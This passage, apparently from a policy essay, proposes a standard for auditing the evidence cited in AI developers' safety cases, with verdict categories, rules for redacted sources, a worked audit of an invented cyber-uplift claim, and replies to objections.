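- **Confirm the passage.** Open the cited document and compare its wording with the premise. Researchers who measure quotation errors work this way.
- **Trace the claim to its original data.** Follow the citations back to a measurement and read how the researchers made it, as Puy and colleagues did for irrigation.
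- **Look for contrary evidence.** Search for failed replications and for studies that the company left out. The one-sided reviews of heart disease and diet show why this matters.
- **Reproduce the result.** Run some of the test again or reanalyse the data. Nuclear applicants call this confirmatory testing.

The table shows how far to go. Each check includes the quicker ones above it.

| Harm if the case is wrong | The conclusion holds without the premise | The conclusion depends on the premise |
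|---|---|---|
| Limited | No check needed | Confirm the passage |
| Serious | Confirm a random sample of passages | Look for contrary evidence |
| Severe | Confirm every passage | Reproduce the result |

"Severe" harm can mean what it meant to the reviewers of DeepMind's case, at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses. "Limited" harm is harm the company could quickly reverse and pay for, and "serious" harm is everything in between.

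The developer shouldn't choose the row alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers estimate the danger themselves and compare their estimate with the developer's. They should consider how bad the harm could be, how much is exposed to it, and whether anyone could bring it under control. DeepMind had written only that its case covered "internal deployment". The reviewers pointed out that exposure could be high if this meant all of Google, where staff might use the model on Search or Android.

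Choosing the column can also take judgement. If the website company adds its filter, the conclusion can hold without the benchmark score, but only once the reviewer has checked that the filter works and would not fail at the same time.

A reviewer can sometimes reproduce a result without repeating the whole study. Nobody can rerun a study of past attacks, but a reviewer could take 20 of the attacks, go back to the incident reports and classify each attack again without looking at the researchers' answers.

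### Four verdicts

| Verdict | When to use it | What happens to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence supports the premise as the argument needs it | It stands until the premise expires |
| Supported in weaker form | The evidence supports a narrower or less certain premise that is still useful to the argument | The author rewrites the premise and narrows the conclusion to match |
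| Unsupported | The reviewer saw the evidence, or found that there was none, and it does not support the premise | It loses its support if it depends on the premise |
| Not checkable | The reviewer could not see the evidence | It rests on the developer's word if it depends on the premise |

The second verdict is the easiest to misuse because it sounds like a compromise. In the invented study, only 41 of 60 attackers used exploit code. The premise "Most attackers in this study used exploit code" is true and still somewhat useful, but the conclusion can now cover only attacks that use exploit code, so the company needs another argument for the rest. If a reviewer corrects the premise but not the conclusion, the safety case looks better but is no sounder.

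An "unsupported" premise may still be true. If there is good evidence against it, the reviewer should add a note, because the company then has to do more than find a better reference. It may have to restrict or withdraw the model while it investigates.

A premise rated "not checkable" should not count as a partial pass. The evidence for it may be excellent, but a reader can't know this, so in the removal test the premise gives the conclusion no verified support. The company can change the verdict by letting someone see the evidence.

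### Confidential and redacted sources

Some secrecy is reasonable, so the standard asks who outside the company has seen the evidence, and doesn't require the company to publish everything.

The reviewer should ask for both the full and the public version of a redacted source. METR received both for its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic again supplied the full text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which describes the redactions. A reviewer with both versions can tell readers whether the missing parts would change their view.

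If the company publishes only a summary, a reviewer who has read the full source should sign a statement that the summary is fair, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audit reports. The statement should also name the premises that rest on the unpublished material. Readers can then see that a premise is "supported, on evidence that only the reviewer has seen", which is better than "not checkable", though they still have to trust the reviewer.

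Governments can sometimes see more than the public. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives unredacted Model Reports, except where national security law requires redactions, so it could check premises that nobody outside the company could otherwise assess.

A company may also refuse to show a source to anyone. If it has no good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, treating the refusal as a sign that the evidence may be bad. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies with good evidence refuse access 20% of the time and companies with bad evidence refuse 60% of the time. A reviewer who was 80% confident in the evidence should be about 57% confident after a refusal. But if a law forbids disclosure whether the evidence is good or bad, the refusal isn't a sign of either, and the reviewer should remain 80% confident.

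The formal verdict is "not checkable" in both situations, but the reviewer should say whether the company gave a reason. Samadi similarly gives partial credit for a redaction that the company explains and little or none for work it doesn't report at all.

### A worked audit

The website company never wrote down its premise that the model gives attackers no other meaningful help. Suppose that it now adds this sentence to its safety case: "Independent testing has shown that the model gives untrained people no meaningful help in planning a cyberattack." It cites a report by an outside evaluator, who in turn cites a benchmark paper. (All of these documents, and the studies and results below, are invented.)

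The conclusion depends on this premise, and an attack on several hospitals could do severe harm, so the reviewer has to carry out all four checks.

The reviewer first has to find out what the company means by "meaningful help", because the definition can decide whether a model counts as providing it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to do harm, but The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote that its models may give such people significant uplift but still do not meet the new threshold.

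The website company agrees that the model gives "meaningful help" if untrained people who use it are noticeably more likely to produce a workable plan than similar people with only a search engine. The premise has to cover the version the company is about to release, which now has a web browser.

The evaluators wrote, "We found no evidence of meaningful help in the conditions we tested." They had spent two weeks testing an earlier version of the model that had no browser. The company left out these conditions and treated the failure to find evidence of meaningful help as proof that the model provides none. If the reviewer stopped here, the verdict would probably be "supported in weaker form".

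The model answered 62 of the benchmark's 200 questions correctly, or 31%. The evaluators treated any score below 50% as showing no meaningful help, and cited the benchmark paper for that threshold. But the paper gives 50% as the average score of 12 security professionals, and suggests that this "may be a useful reference point" for comparing models. It did not test whether a model that scores below 50% helps untrained people.

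The evaluators turned the paper's cautious suggestion into a firm threshold in their report. It was also a threshold for the wrong thing, because someone who could answer only 10% of the questions alone might learn a lot from a model that can answer 31%, even though a professional would not.

The model's answers are in a confidential appendix because the questions could be useful to attackers. The company lets the reviewer read the appendix at the company's office. Of the 138 failures, 24 were refusals. If a user found a way around the refusals and the model then answered all 24 questions correctly, its score would be 43%. The reviewer publishes the number of refusals and a signed statement about what the appendix contains, but none of the questions.

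**Contrary evidence.** The reviewer finds a trial by university researchers, who gave 40 untrained volunteers a harmless planning exercise. Nine of the 20 who used a similar model succeeded, compared with four of the 20 who had only a search engine. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 9% of the time. The trial is weak evidence and tested a different model, but it is the only evidence so far that measures help to untrained people.

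The reviewer reruns 50 randomly chosen questions. With the evaluators' version and settings, the model gets 15 right, or 30%, so the evaluators seem to have reported their result accurately. With the release version and its browser, it gets 24 right, or 48%. With so few questions, the release version's true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 62%, so the reviewer can't tell whether it is below even the evaluators' threshold.

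| Check | Main finding | What the company can now say |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the passage | The company left out the test conditions | Evaluators found no evidence of meaningful help from an earlier version without a browser |
| Trace to the data | The 50% line was the professionals' average and did not measure help | That version scored 31% on a test where 12 professionals averaged 50% |
| Look for contrary evidence | A small trial suggests that a similar model may help | The same, with the trial mentioned alongside it |
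| Reproduce the result | The score rises to 48% with the release version | The release version scored 48% on a sample of 50 questions |

The last entry in the table is true, but it describes a test score, and the argument requires a premise about help to attackers. The premise is therefore rated "unsupported", with a note about the university trial.

The company's top claim was that offering the model would not noticeably raise the risk of a damaging cyberattack. The company now has to replace that claim with something like "We have not shown whether offering the model would raise this risk." The reviewer hasn't shown that the model is dangerous either.

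The company could repair the case in at least two ways. It could run a larger trial like the university's, using the release version. Or it could rely on its filter and claim only that the model will not noticeably raise the risk while the filter is working. That conclusion would depend on new premises about how many requests the filter catches and how quickly staff would notice if it failed, and the reviewer would have to check those too.

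The second check alone removed the company's support for its premise, so a reviewer with little time could reasonably have stopped there. But the rerun was still useful to the company because it suggested that adding a browser had made the old score outdated.

### Objections to the standard

Checks like these might delay a company by weeks while a competitor releases its model. Suppose a case has 100 citations and its conclusion depends on eight of them. In the worked audit, tracing the data might take one day, looking for contrary evidence another, and the rerun three more. At that rate, checking the eight premises would take 40 working days, and confirming the other 92 passages at ten minutes each would add about two. The whole audit would take one person about two months, or a team of three about three weeks.

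That is roughly half the effort that went into the review of DeepMind's case, although that review also examined the argument itself. The team of three could do some of the work while the company is still testing its model. The EU code suggests at least 20 working days for most model tests, which is longer than the team would need. For a case where the possible harm is limited, confirming the eight important passages would take less than an hour and a half.

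Money is unlikely to be a problem for the largest developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years. A small company with a dangerous model might struggle to pay, but that seems a poor reason for its users to accept more risk. Delay is a more serious problem if the model would do a lot of good. The standard doesn't determine how to weigh delay against the risk, but applying it shows decision-makers which premises nobody has checked.

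A second worry is that checking would turn into box-ticking, and a table of verdicts would add to what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". Brundage and colleagues warn that people tend to aim for what an audit measures instead of the result it is meant to produce. A developer might, for example, write very cautious premises so that every source supports them.

The rule about narrowing the conclusion deals with that trick, because a case built on weak premises can reach only a weak conclusion. The best remedy for careless reviewers is probably to have a second person check a few premises without seeing the first person's verdicts. If they often disagree, the standard is too vague or one of them isn't reading the sources. This check would also be a sensible first test of the standard, and the standard could fail it, since two careful people may well disagree about whether a weaker premise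 is still useful.

A reviewer only has to keep checking until further checks are unlikely to change the decision. A standard that promised certainty might require endless checking, because the benchmark score depends on an answer key, the key depends on textbooks, and the textbooks cite other work. In the worked audit, even a perfect answer key would not have made the benchmark a measure of help to untrained people, so the reviewer had no reason to open the textbooks. Somebody also has to check the reviewer, but they can work from samples. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

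The objection about publication is the hardest to answer. DeepMind drew criticism because it published a clear safety case, and a rival that published nothing would have avoided it. If reviewers apply the standard only to published cases, companies may publish less, or replace citations with unsourced assertions that reviewers can't trace.

Reviewers can remove part of this incentive by treating a premise without a source as "unsupported" and giving no credit for unpublished work. They can also credit companies that disclose their own doubts, as DeepMind's reviewers did. They can let companies fix mistakes before a review comes out, or update the review to reflect corrections, as METR did for Anthropic. A company that can correct its case this way has less to fear from publishing it.

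But none of this helps if a company can release its model without publishing a safety case. The EU code partly solves the problem for its signatories, who have to give the AI Office a Model Report even if the public never sees the full version. Elsewhere, customers, insurers or governments would have to insist on a safety case before they accept a model. Until they do, the standard will mostly expose faults in the safety cases of companies that were willing to publish them.
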